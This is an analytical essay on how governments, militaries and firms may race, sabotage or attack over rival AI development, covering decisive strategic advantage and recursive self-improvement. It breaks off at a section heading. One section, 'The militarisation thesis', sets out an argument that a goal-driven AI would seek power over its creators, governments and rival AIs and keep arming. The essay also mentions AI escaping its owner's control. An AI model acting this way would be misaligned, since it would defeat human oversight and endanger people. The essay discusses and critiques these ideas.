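# Rival AI systems as a perceived threat: arms races, preventive attack and the motives of governments, militaries and firms

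## The argument and its basic terms

Governments, armed forces and companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and researchers in international relations and AI policy have begun to ask whether that competition could lead to conflict. They are concerned with what people might do to one another over AI. If an advanced system could win wars or produce a large part of a country's wealth, a rival's progress towards one looks dangerous. Anyone who sees it that way has a reason to speed up their own work, sabotage the rival's project or, in the extreme case, bomb it.

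Most of this writing concerns the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI development. Talk of a race is already common in Washington. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The paper adds that China does not yet appear determined to race towards the most extreme forms of AI.

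### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Burdette and Demelash (2025) use roughly this definition in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. Rendall and colleagues use a stricter one, which requires AI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. A system as good as an average analyst would be useful, but a million copies of one as good as the best weapons designers might change the outcome of a war. People may therefore disagree about how dangerous AGI would be only because they have different systems in mind.

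Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many writers expect it to follow soon after AGI, since AI that can do AI research could help build a better successor, which could then build a better one still. Rendall and colleagues call this feedback an "intelligence explosion" and also cite sceptics who doubt it will happen. Much of the fear of rivals depends on this feedback, because a lead of a few months might matter far more at the start of such a process than it does today.

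A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI. Unlike an algorithm, compute has a location and draws electricity, so a rival can estimate it, restrict its supply or attack it. A model's capabilities are much harder to observe, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes and missiles.

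Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by threatening harm that outweighs what the opponent would gain. It works only if the opponent believes the threat and can tell which act would trigger retaliation. Nuclear deterrence between the great powers depends on each side's ability to destroy the other even after a first strike.

### The argument

Different authors assemble the case from different parts, but in explicit form it runs like this:

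1. People in power treat the most capable AI as a weapon, or as a means of gaining and keeping wealth.
2. A rival's lead in such AI could be very large.
3. The rival cannot prove that it will not exploit its lead.
4. Acting early looks cheaper than waiting.
5. Therefore governments, militaries and firms race, sabotage or attack.

The four premises don't guarantee the conclusion, because they supply only a motive, and people with a motive often do nothing because they lack the means or have stronger reasons to hold back. The conclusion is better read as a claim that the temptation to act grows as the premises come closer to being true. This reading is consistent with the view of Burdette and Demelash, who take the pressure seriously but judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The argument can also hold for some of the three outcomes and not others. For example, a government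 that would never bomb a nuclear-armed rival can still spend more on its own programme.

The final version of RAND's study gives the argument some independent support, at least as a list of factors to examine. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the study's four variables: the character of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of the various preventive strategies, their costs, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The expected shift in power depends on how valuable AI is and how large a lead could be. Leaders who cannot trust a stronger rival's promises are more likely to think conflict is inevitable. Effectiveness and costs together determine whether acting early looks better than waiting.

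Each premise could be refuted, though by different kinds of evidence. Evidence that advanced AI seldom yields power would count against the first. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that AGI would not automatically give its owner geopolitical dominance. The owner would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks, at a cost that compares well with other options, and sometimes this could prove unworkable. This weakens the first premise but doesn't defeat it, because the argument only needs AGI to yield power in some cases that matter. The premise also holds if AI has either military or economic value, so a critic has to show that both are small. For example, AI that was useless in battle but doubled a country's income would still leave that country better able to buy conventional weapons.

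A very large lead would be impossible if followers reliably caught up within months, through espionage or their own research. Such a lead would also matter much less militarily if nuclear deterrence survived the arrival of AGI. Two forecasts disagree about whether it would, and neither can yet be tested against experience. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that deterrence would survive, because countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, instead imagines swarms of mouse-sized drones that slip behind enemy lines and disable the nuclear forces there, so that a war would be "no contest".

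A trustworthy method of proof would defeat the third premise. Inspectors might verify what a rival's systems can do, or some arrangement might bind the rival's future conduct. Political scientists call the lack of such an arrangement a commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help countries make binding commitments. But checking a rival's present capabilities would not be enough if the worry is what its leaders will want once they are stronger.

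Whether acting early seems less risky than waiting depends largely on the action. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Leaders who accepted this would not regard an attack as low-risk, but they might still regard a race that way unless they were shown that hurrying is itself dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue from the racers' own assumptions that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and if states put survival first, then a race raises the risk of both great-power war and losing control of the AI.

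Even if every premise is true, the conclusion could fail to describe how governments and firms behave. If they had repeatedly felt this kind of pressure and held back, the pressure would be weaker than the argument suggests.

### Threat as a judgement

To call a rival a threat is to judge both what it can do and what it intends to do, and either judgement can be mistaken. People act on these judgements whether or not they are correct, so a government that wrongly believes a neighbour is months away from an overwhelming weapon has the same motive as one that believes it correctly. Showing that a threat is not real is therefore not enough to defeat a premise about motive.

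The premises can be read as claims about AI, which the evidence described above could refute, or as claims about what leaders believe about AI. Only the second reading explains behaviour directly, and on that reading a refutation changes nothing until leaders hear of it and accept it. Rendall and colleagues argue similarly that fears of a disarming nuclear first strike might make states quick to launch in a crisis even if those fears are unjustified. The RAND study rates preventive attack most likely where leaders believe that AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages". Clark infers that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become, which most people would think sensible, could make an attack more likely.

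In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Oscar Delaney expects China to watch American AI development closely and American security to be too weak to prevent it. He therefore thinks that whether China believes American superintelligence would disempower it is closely related to whether this is true, though the two questions are not identical. However, he notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear sceptical that today's language models will scale to superintelligence.

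Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no concrete experience of it. They think this disbelief may reduce the risk of preventive war, even as it leads states to neglect the danger of uncontrolled AI. But they expect states to be much more willing to risk war if a rival's leading systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

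Intentions are harder to observe than capabilities, and outsiders will often infer them from limited evidence. Stokes's report recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. A commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Military strikes on China’s data centers* (2026), presented the report as a sign that American containment of Chinese technology had slipped into "fantasies of force", and stressed the think tank's ties to official Washington. A newspaper polemic is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe, but this one shows how easily a study of options can be read as a statement of intent.

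### Why governments watch relative power

Governments worry about their rivals' strength because no authority stands above them. Courts and police can punish a burglar or a firm that breaks a contract, but they cannot reliably compel a great power to keep its word. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a common government rather than disorder. Under anarchy a country's safety depends on its own strength and that of its allies, and strength is relative. If two economies of equal size grow at 3 and 10 per cent a year, the faster one will be nearly twice the size of the other after a decade. The slower country will be richer than before, but it may no longer be able to refuse the other's demands.

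Rendall and colleagues trace the idea that uneven growth causes wars back to Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. They add that a state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence could replace anarchy with a hierarchy that it heads. Steps one side takes to avoid being subordinated may frighten the other, a pattern known as the security dilemma.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

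A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger, even though the rival is not about to attack. Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon and the reactor was not yet operating. A government launches a preemptive attack because it believes a rival is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, although historians still dispute whether Egypt was about to attack.

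By this standard, a strike on a data centre to keep a rival from completing AGI would be preventive, but writers on AI often call it preemptive. A CNAS commentary (2025) uses "military preemption" for a policy of ensuring that no one can build AGI, and the Global Times commentary uses "preemptive strike" for an attack on Chinese facilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence in which states threaten to disable any rival's bid for AI dominance, and they use the stricter term, "preventive sabotage".

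Calling an attack "preemptive" suggests that the other side was about to strike, and many people who would excuse such an attack would condemn one based only on a forecast. Advanced AI may blur this distinction somewhat. If a rival were days from running a system that its owners meant to use at once to disarm everyone else, finishing the system would be close to the first move of an attack. But this scenario assumes that the rival has a very large lead and hostile intentions, and both assumptions are disputed.

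### Where the argument came from

The modern form of the argument owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether the first project to build a superintelligent machine could use it to take control of the world. He expected the gap between the first project and the second to widen because further improvement would become easier as the machine improved. He also considered how states might react, including through preventive action, if a rival were close to gaining such an advantage.

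In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, a chapter in a 2019 collection on AI safety, Turchin and Denkenberger doubted that the first system would be so far ahead. They calculated that if a thousand teams each succeeded at a random time within one year, the first would lead the second by about eight hours. They conceded that most existing teams were not working on general intelligence, so the figure illustrates how a crowded field shortens leads and is not a forecast. They argued that if several systems were of comparable strength, almost any AI with far-reaching goals would have reason to acquire the means to defeat its rivals.

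Their chapter also contains an early version of the claim that a rival cannot prove its good intentions. Two benevolent AIs might show each other their source code as evidence that they mean to cooperate, but source code can be faked, and if cooperation cannot be proved to all sides, all of them have to arm. The parties that fear each other in that passage are AIs, while in much of the later literature, including Katzke and Futerman's paper and that of Hendrycks and colleagues, they are human governments, which already have armies and a long history of fearing one another.

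### Who has something to lose

The argument concerns governments, militaries and firms. Governments stand to lose the most, since a rival with an overwhelming lead could dictate terms to them or end their rule. For militaries, the danger is that their existing forces could lose their value. A navy's missile submarines, for example, deter only while they stay hidden, and some analysts fear that AI could find them. Officers responsible for such forces may become alarmed before their political superiors do, because much of their work is guarding against unlikely dangers.

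Firms stand to lose their markets and the money they have sunk in chips and data centres. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes two races, one among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers. Companies, unlike states, have courts and governments above them, so a rival's success ordinarily threatens their profits or their survival as businesses, not anyone's life. They can also present their commercial rivalry as a national one. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such a policy would benefit an American AI company whether or not it made the United States safer.

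## AI as a weapon and as a source of wealth

The first premise is that people in power treat the most capable AI as a weapon, or as a means of gaining and keeping wealth. Official documents are fairly direct evidence of whether they do. Whether they are right depends on how, and how quickly, AI capability turns into power. For example, a country six months ahead of its rivals gains little from a use of AI that takes six years to set up.

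### Five routes to power

In his report for CNAS, Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI exists or is imminent, and lists five ways in which it could alter the balance between the United States and China:

1. It could raise economic growth and productive capacity.
2. It could give its owner more influence over what people around the world read and believe.
3. It could provide new military capabilities.
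4. It could escape its owner's control or pursue aims its owner did not intend, on a large scale.
5. It could have political effects further down the line, for example if automation caused unrest.

Stokes thinks each of these would work in complicated ways and have limits. The last two could hurt the leading country at least as much as its rivals. The government that automated its economy fastest would also be the first to face the resulting unemployment, so Stokes recommends programmes to cushion the effects of AGI on society.

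Most writers who fear a rival's AI are thinking of economic growth and military capability, often both. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a possible "wonder weapon" that could break through cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. It also describes growth so fast that it would redistribute power between countries. Such a weapon could matter within days, while growth would take years to change what a country can afford.

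Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* instead treats information as the most acute route to harm. AI can put instructions for weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people and help attackers break into the networks that run power and water supplies. The paper argues that AGI would cause strategic surprise only if its applications were visible and armed forces had built them into their capabilities. Those conditions would be hard to meet for most military uses, though perhaps less so for cyberattacks.

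### The Pentagon's strategy

The clearest official statement of the view of AI as a weapon comes from the United States. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed an AI strategy for what the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Under the strategy, the department aims to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins".

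He orders seven projects, each under a single leader who must report progress monthly and give a first demonstration within six months. In one, elite units and technology companies look for new ways to use AI in combat and to fight against it. Another develops AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target. A third aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The other four cover simulation, deterrence, office work, and access to leading AI models for the department's three million staff.

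The rules on procurement and risk are more revealing than the projects. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", and the department is to use models free of company policies that restrict lawful military applications. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment normally means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers or users intend.

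This supports the first premise as a claim about what leaders believe. A government that tells its officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war is treating AI as a weapon. However, a strategy paper is also meant to get a bureaucracy to act, so its author has reason to exaggerate the urgency. The Cipher Brief, an American outlet on national security, reported that funding did not follow the announcement. The memorandum also does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Hegseth wants the armed forces to adopt the models that companies already sell, and he calls cycle time and adoption rates the "decisive variables". He could hold this view even if he believed that AI will never exceed human ability.

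### China's statements

Chinese leaders have also described AI as something to win. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, reports that by April 2025 Xi Jinping had urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. China's 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, calls for exploring paths to AGI, for AI models tailored to particular industries, and for valuable applications that will drive their use.

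Analysts disagree about how much AGI matters to Beijing. An analyst writing for the Jamestown Foundation argues that the leadership sees frontier research and wide use as reinforcing each other, and rejects the idea that it cares only about practical applications. Stokes finds a "messy and still-developing mix" of motives. He thinks AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley. Both accounts are consistent with the premise, which requires only that leaders see capable AI as a source of strength or income.

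At least some military theorists in China are also interested in AGI. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, of the College of Joint Operations at China's National Defence University, discussed it in the armed forces' official newspaper, in an article translated as *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. The American military scholar Ben Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, calls AGI the ultimate asymmetric weapon, meaning one that the other side cannot answer in kind. Professional military authors are paid to imagine future wars, so their articles are evidence that officers are considering the idea, but little evidence of whether their governments have adopted it.

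### Cyber offence

Of AI's military uses, breaking into computer systems is the one with the most direct evidence today. Attackers look for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an intruder in. Until someone notices and repairs a flaw, attackers who know about it can exploit it. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) treats Anthropic's model Mythos as a glimpse of the growing stakes between the United States and China, because the model could find previously undetected vulnerabilities.

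How much power such a model gives one country depends partly on who else has one. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, grants that a single AI far ahead of the others in the military and security side of coding could destabilise the balance of power. He thinks the problem would be much smaller if many firms sold similar abilities to most customers, presumably because defenders could then find the same flaws as attackers and repair them. Restricting access to such a model would therefore keep it from criminals, but also from foreign defenders, who would have to trust an American company's account of how it was used.

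### Slower military uses

Elsewhere in warfare, a better model takes much longer to produce a stronger force. The Cipher Brief estimates that the best American models are three to seven months ahead of openly available Chinese ones. It calls this lead "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted in the article, considers the main obstacle to be turning a prototype into a system that soldiers trust. This requires clean data, secure places to run the software, clear lines of authority, and connections to equipment not designed for AI.

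Connectivity is a further obstacle. The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access to its models only through the cloud, so the armed forces cannot build them into weapons or sensors. An enemy would try to cut such connections early in a war. Ukraine's use of AI in drones shows that armed forces can overcome these difficulties under pressure, although those systems are far narrower than a frontier model.

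Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that a fully integrated AGI could make better decisions than human commanders and would certainly make faster ones, but that existing political and military realities make both advantages less revolutionary than they sound. A brilliant plan still needs ships and ammunition, for example, and a decision that takes a machine one second may wait a day for a president's approval. The paper adds that policymakers who accepted this would have little reason to pursue AGI in secret or at great speed. The Pentagon's strategy suggests that American policymakers do not accept it, at least as regards speed.

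### How income could compound

The economic half of the premise rests on the idea that AI could speed up economic growth. Economists usually explain a country's output by its labour, its capital (machines, buildings and software) and its total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Today labour limits the other two. A factory owner who keeps buying machines eventually runs out of workers to operate them, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before.

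If machines could do all the work, that limit would disappear. Suppose an automated factory earns enough in a year to pay for half of another one, and its owner reinvests everything. The number of factories then grows by half each year, so one factory becomes about 58 after a decade. Automating research would add a second feedback loop, since better designs would raise the output of every factory and the extra income would pay for more research. Shortages of land, energy and raw materials would eventually slow both loops, but perhaps only after the leading country's economy had grown enormously.

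*The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the White House's Economic Report of the President, cites Hanson for the view that AI able to perform all human tasks would bring explosive growth, but it leaves AGI out of its analysis and studies narrower systems. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. Moll and Imas (2026) collect several and add their own in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* The table below shows what each forecast would mean for a country whose rival starts with an economy of the same size and keeps growing at 2 per cent, roughly the current American rate.

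| Annual growth | Source of the figure | Size after ten years (start = 1) | Size relative to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5% | Moll and Imas, as a reasonable baseline | 1.5–1.6 | 1.2–1.3 times |
| 10–15% | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2.6–4.0 | 2.1–3.3 times |
| 30% | Leopold Aschenbrenner | 13.8 | 11 times |
| 100% | Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, as Moll and Imas read him | 1,024 | 840 times |

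In the first row, the faster country becomes noticeably richer than its rival, but similar gaps have opened between countries without a war. In the third row, it could outproduce its rival in nearly everything. Aschenbrenner draws this conclusion in *The Free World Must Prevail*, which describes robot factories making millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. On this view, wealth is dangerous because it can be turned into weapons, so the economic threat from a rival's AI is also a military one.

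Moll and Imas think that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but that it will reach national income only after long and variable delays. They consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years. In *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026), a columnist based in Oxford makes a simpler calculation. Manufacturing, law and banking make up roughly 20 per cent of the American and British economies, so if AI doubled productivity there, total output would rise by only 20 per cent, or less than two percentage points a year over a decade.

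The calculation shows how the unautomated part of an economy limits total growth. If people still wanted the same mix of goods and services, output would rise by only a quarter even if those sectors needed no workers and the freed fifth of the workforce moved into everything else. But the calculation assumes that AI will have little effect on care, construction and hospitality. This is plausible for chatbots, but machines that can do all human work could by definition do those jobs too. The economists who expect modest growth and the technologists who expect explosive growth therefore disagree mainly about how soon AI will be able to do the hardest remaining tasks.

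### The fear of losing wealth

Compounding growth would worry people who are already rich, because much of what they own is valuable only while human work is scarce. A law firm sells its lawyers' time, and a government depends largely on taxes from wages. The Korea Times column cites an estimate by its author's research group that up to half of the jobs in Britain and the United States are vulnerable to automation.

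Countries that rely on cheap labour have more to fear. In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Proenca (2026) writes that if robots drive growth at the frontier, "whoever owns the robots gets rich". Since the Second World War, poor countries have caught up by exporting goods made with a lot of cheap labour. Proenca expects this path to close because cheap workers offer no advantage when machines are cheaper. He is writing about development rather than war, but any government whose prosperity depends on its workforce has the same reason to worry.

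The White House paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) predicts significant gains in American productivity and growth from AI. Its title comes from historians' name for the period when industrialising Europe pulled away from China and the rest of the world. Chinese readers know that their country spent much of the following century under foreign pressure. A RAND report uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that, like Europe's, reinforces itself instead of fading.

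Delaying autonomous AI could also mean giving up a great deal of wealth. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) modelled the difference between a future with autonomous AI agents and one in which AI only assists human workers. Sytsma estimates that forgoing the agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought benefits outside the model, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk. A finance minister who accepted this estimate would have a strong economic reason not to delay, even without a rival.

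Still, the fear of losing wealth is a weaker reason for hostility than the fear of a weapon. A country that lacks the best AI can often share in the gains by buying AI services or shares in the companies that provide them, but it can't buy safety from a superior army in the same way. The economic motive becomes dangerous mainly when the leader in AI might refuse to sell, and China has already seen this happen with American export controls on advanced chips.

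### The militarisation thesis

So far, people have done all the fearing and arming. Turchin and Denkenberger place their claim that AI systems would arm against one another within a longer argument, in which AI becomes military whatever its makers wanted. They define militarisation broadly, to include any means of killing an opponent or changing his will without negotiation, together with the strategic postures needed to win. Their argument has seven steps:

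1. An AI has goals that cover the whole Earth or have no limit in time. The goals may be benevolent.
2. Others could frustrate these goals, including the AI's own creators, governments, competing research teams and other AIs. The AI therefore has reason to gain power over all of them.
3. Several AIs may appear close together, so none can expect to win without a struggle, and each arms against the rest.
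4. An AI that would prefer to pursue other aims must adopt military ones for a time or lose to an AI that has.
5. An AI that works with its owners improves faster than one that must first escape from them. The owners keenest to use AI for power are probably military, so military projects pull ahead.
6. Armed forces meanwhile hand more functions to AI, from drones and logistics to strategic planning, until the two developments merge.
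7. The arming never stops, because some further enemy is always possible. The AI's original purpose gets lost, much as the Soviet Union spent on its military what it had promised to its workers.

Steps 1 to 4 and step 7 require an AI that has lasting goals of its own and acts on them. Turchin and Denkenberger expect systems without such goals to have too little effect on world events to matter, and say little about them. This skips over the case that most concerns governments, an obedient system controlled by an ambitious owner. Step 4 is also too strong. Iceland has no army but survives because allies protect it, and an unarmed AI might likewise survive under rules that others enforced.

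Step 6 requires only armed forces, and Hegseth's memorandum is a detailed order to carry it out. Step 5 requires ambitious owners and an AI that cooperates with them. Step 5's prediction has been less accurate so far, because companies, not armies, build the leading models. The political scientist Adam Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the ability to develop new models and the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses lie mostly in private laboratories. The Cipher Brief reports that when Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon could only label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Turchin and Denkenberger did foresee that governments might seize civilian research once its military value became clear, as happened at the start of the Manhattan Project.

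The argument is almost as strong if one replaces the AI with its owners throughout. Governments already have lasting goals, rivals who could thwart those goals and a habit of arming. Turchin and Denkenberger concede this in their conclusion, where they expect owners to use even an AI perfectly aligned with their wishes in a bid for domination. The first premise would therefore still hold if the technical problem of making AI obey were solved. An AI with its own military aims would add to the danger, but people can regard a rival's AI as a weapon without believing it has such aims.

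### AI as a general-purpose technology

Many economists and some strategists think that comparing AI to a weapon is misleading. They regard it as a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use and that pays off only as they reorganise around it. Electricity is the standard example. Factories that simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and methods. In a paper on productivity, RAND researchers suggest that the economic effects of AI may also take time to appear.

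If this is right, inventing the technology first matters less than using it widely. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that AI has no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one, and that the economic gains go to whoever spreads AI through industry fastest. It says China is probably ahead in this, citing the country's 54 per cent share of the world's industrial robot installations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* goes further, arguing that neither the United States nor China need be the largest beneficiary, since the gains will also depend on labour markets, public finances and society's readiness for change.

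The objection is strong against the idea that one laboratory's breakthrough would at once make its country dominant, but weaker against the first premise. Countries that industrialised with electricity became much stronger than those that did not, even though its inventors gained no empire from it. A government may fear a slow shift in power like this as well as a sudden one. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a political science preprint, similarly argues that scholars tend to treat AI as a separate capability, when it may reshape the sources of national power themselves.

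The objection also does not apply to uses of AI that need hardly any adoption. An intelligence agency that obtains a model able to find unknown flaws in a rival's networks can use it the same week, with a small staff and no change to the rest of the economy. A three-month lead matters little to an army that needs five years to retrain, but it could be long enough for the agency to break into a power grid and leave hidden access behind. That access may remain even after defenders get comparable tools and the advantage fades.

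Hanson notes that AI has improved fastest in mathematics and coding, where a computer can easily check the answers, and that nobody knows whether superhuman skill in those fields would carry over to the many other tasks in an economy or a war. If it doesn't, whoever leads in AI would have a formidable cyber weapon but otherwise a fairly ordinary technology. If it does, the same system that breaks into networks could soon design missiles and run factories, and the delays in adoption that make AI resemble electricity would shrink.

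## Decisive strategic advantage

The second premise is that a rival's lead in AI could be very large. In the strongest version of this premise, the lead would give the rival a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites Bostrom's definition of this as a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a more exact definition, the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely.

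The standard for a decisive strategic advantage is demanding. A country that met it could impose its will on every rival, even over matters the rival would normally fight for, such as its territory or the survival of its government. It could do so without suffering retaliation that made victory pointless, and no rival could later catch up.

Many large advantages fall short of a decisive strategic advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe in those years and then ended the American lead by building its own bomb. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, an example Fearon uses, but they gave it no power over its larger neighbours. Economic primacy isn't enough either. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia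 on the matters Russia cares about most. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk.

Some people think AI would remove the usual limits on dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes their belief in a "phase change", after which the leader could keep or even widen its lead forever. It cites Hendrycks and his co-authors, who compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison is imperfect because the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear-armed state, could not destroy Spanish cities.

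### How a small lead could grow

Leading developers today are months apart, which seems far too short a lead for any of them to achieve domination. The case for a decisive advantage therefore relies on AI speeding up AI research enough to turn a short lead into a long one.

Suppose one AI developer is six months ahead of another, measured in months of research at today's pace. While both work at the same speed, the gap stays at six months. If the leader's AI then takes over most of the research and makes it five times faster, the leader makes 30 months of progress over the next half-year. The follower makes six, which only brings it to where the leader started, so the gap grows to 30 months. How the gap changes after that depends on whether the follower speeds up too and how long the faster pace lasts.

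| Gap in months of research at today's pace | At the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither developer speeds up | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the leader speeds up | 6 | 30 | 54 |
| The follower also speeds up, on reaching the leader's starting point | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| Both speed up in turn, but each for only six months | 6 | 30 | 6 |

In the third row the follower is still six months behind, but in those six months the leader made as much progress as it would have made in two and a half years at the old pace. Once research accelerates, the number of months by which a rival trails is a poor guide to the difference in ability.

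The example assumes that the speed-up is sudden and then constant, that one unit can measure progress at every stage, and that neither side runs short of chips or electricity. It also assumes that the follower does not copy, steal or sabotage the leader's work. Changing any of these assumptions could shrink the gap, but a speed-up that kept growing would widen it.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord accepts the basic mechanism, warning that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and so make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. He also identifies a limit. Researchers often model the growth rate of an AI's capability, A, as proportional to A raised to some power. If the power is 1, growth is exponential. If it is greater than 1, capability approaches infinity at a definite date. Nobody expects infinite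 capability, but a leader that followed such a curve even part of the way would leave almost any follower far behind.

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching such a date, for example if the growth rate is proportional to A multiplied by its logarithm. Reaching one also requires the "generation time", which is how long an AI takes to help produce its successor, to shrink towards zero. This will be hard because experiments and training runs take time. If each generation took three months, a six-month lead would be worth two generations, however much each one improved on the last.

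Even a wide gap in ability might not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it plausible that dominating competitors would require being at capability level 30 while the competitors were at level 15. They think advocates of racing imagine that, at some level of capability, a lead of just one level would be enough. If the larger gap is needed, a lead of today's size would never be enough by itself, and much depends on whether AI research accelerates.

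### Evidence on self-reinforcing research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have tried to estimate how strong the feedback is. They ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as researchers and chips. Their basic model has a simple condition:

a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of new discoveries when existing algorithms improve by 1 per cent, excluding any help from AI. It is usually well below 1 because the easy ideas run out. The feedback through AI is b × c, where b is the percentage rise in the AI's capability when algorithms improve by 1 per cent, and c is the percentage rise in the rate of discovery when capability rises by 1 per cent. With invented values of 0.4 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.8 for c, the total, a + b × c, is 0.8, which is below 1, so the acceleration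 dies out. If AI became a more useful researcher, raising c to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and the acceleration would sustain itself.

For real AI systems, the paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It finds that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. A rough calculation from the gains that AI engineers report puts the increase at about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026, although the feedback had recently been getting stronger.

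The 9 per cent figure is uncertain because it rests partly on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Even if it is right, the fivefold speed-up in the example is still possible, since that requires a large gain in productivity but doesn't require the gain to lead to further gains. But if the gain fades as ideas become harder to find, the follower would have a chance to catch up, as in the last row of the table.

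Cunningham and colleagues also describe bottlenecks that could weaken the feedback as AI improves. Some research steps might still need human judgement, or developers might run short of data or of computing power for experiments. They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones, since an AI could become excellent at optimising AI training without becoming much better at other valuable work. A country with such a system would have a large lead in AI research but might gain little military or economic advantage from it.

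### The claimed route past nuclear retaliation

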